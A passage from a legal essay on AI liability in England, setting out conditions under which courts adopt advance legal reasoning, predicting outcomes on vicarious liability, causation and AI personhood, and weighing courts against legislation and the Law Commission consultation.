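In Alice's case, a framework might matter most as proof of what the developer of the underlying model knew. These documents mainly cover catastrophes, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and contain little about tasks like booking a class. But if the developer had published test results showing that its model could break into protected servers, the developer could hardly argue that a break-in was unforeseeable.

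### Four conditions for uptake

The earlier examples suggest four conditions that make a court more likely to use advance reasoning. Anyone can check them before a case is decided.

1. A judge or public body stands behind the work. The taskforce's cryptoasset statement and the European Data Protection Board's opinions had this advantage.
2. A court can adopt the answer without departing from binding authority. Burk's criticism of trespass claims met this condition in *Hamidi*, and the argument for extending conversion to bitcoin failed it in *Yuen*.
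3. The work answers a narrow question that the judge has to decide. The Board's opinion on changing lead regulators settled the Rome case, while its much broader opinion on AI models left the Cologne judges to do most of the weighing.
4. The parties or the judge can find it easily when the first case arrives.

A sponsor seems to be the least essential of these. The court in *Davis v. Davis* borrowed its categories from a professional society and a law professor, and no public body had endorsed either. Fit with existing law matters most, as *Yuen* shows.

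The conditions yield predictions about questions on which there is still little or no case law.

| Question | Sponsor | Fits existing law | Narrow | Available | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone be vicariously liable for an AI system? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | English courts adopt the taskforce's "no" |
| Does an agent's own act break the chain of causation? | Yes | By analogy | Yes | Yes | Courts probably use the comparison with children |
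| Must a general-purpose developer prevent misuse? | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Courts decide on the facts and cite the statement for general principles |
| Should an AI system be a legal person? | No | No | No | Yes | Courts avoid the question |

The first prediction is the most likely to come true, but a citation would be weak evidence of influence because a judge would almost certainly reach the same conclusion without the statement. The question about an agent's own act is a much better test, because comparing software to a child is unusual enough that its appearance in a judgment would probably show where the judge or one of the lawyers had found it. If English courts decide several agent cases after hearing that comparison and never use it, the four conditions will have been poor predictors. Researchers can avoid survivorship bias by listing the statement's propositions now and recording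 what happens to each.

Air Canada is the one company that came close to arguing that an AI has legal personality. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal understood it to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. Scholars who want to influence courts would do better to work on a narrower question, such as whose knowledge counts when an AI agent makes a contract. The court in *Quoine* answered that only for software that follows fixed rules, and the taskforce left contract formation out of its statement. The question is likely to arise soon and still has no official answer in English law.

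### Will legislatures and regulators matter more?

Many people working on AI governance doubt that courts are the right audience. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, called the existing law "patchy and confused" in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee is particularly concerned that powerful developers can use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses often have fewer resources and less ability to prevent harm. That concern is hard to reconcile with the taskforce's confidence in contract as the main way to allocate risk. A&O Shearman describes part of the same problem when it calls application developers a "squeezed middle" between their customers and their model suppliers.

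*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers. Courts cannot create most of these measures. They can decide whether Company Y was careless, but they cannot set up a regulator, require every developer to test its agents, or extend the 1987 Act to software that its words do not cover. As a model for AI agents, the think tank interface looks instead to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which allocates responsibility by who is in control.

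Unlike litigation, legislation does not depend on a victim who can afford to sue or on parties who refuse to settle. It can make someone pay even if nobody was careless. Legislatures will almost certainly matter more than courts in deciding who bears the loss when an AI system fails through no one's fault.

Legislation will not replace courts. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) predicts that disputes will reach judges long before any comprehensive liability law exists. The EU proposed its AI Liability Directive in 2022 and abandoned it less than three years later, so advance work aimed only at legislators can have no effect. Nor does a statute guarantee that victims recover compensation. The Law Commission notes that few cases have been reported under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 in almost 40 years, and that these suggest claimants have trouble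 proving defect and causation.

For most people who want to comment on AI liability in England, responding to the Law Commission's consultation is probably a better use of time than writing an article for judges. The consultation is open until 14 January 2027, its questions are specific, and the answers it produces could become binding. As with section 69, though, the companies that make and sell AI are more likely to respond than the people their products will harm. The Commission has invited consumers and consumer groups to respond, but someone in Ben's position, who has never used an AI agent and only stores photographs online, is unlikely to do so unless a group responds on his behalf.
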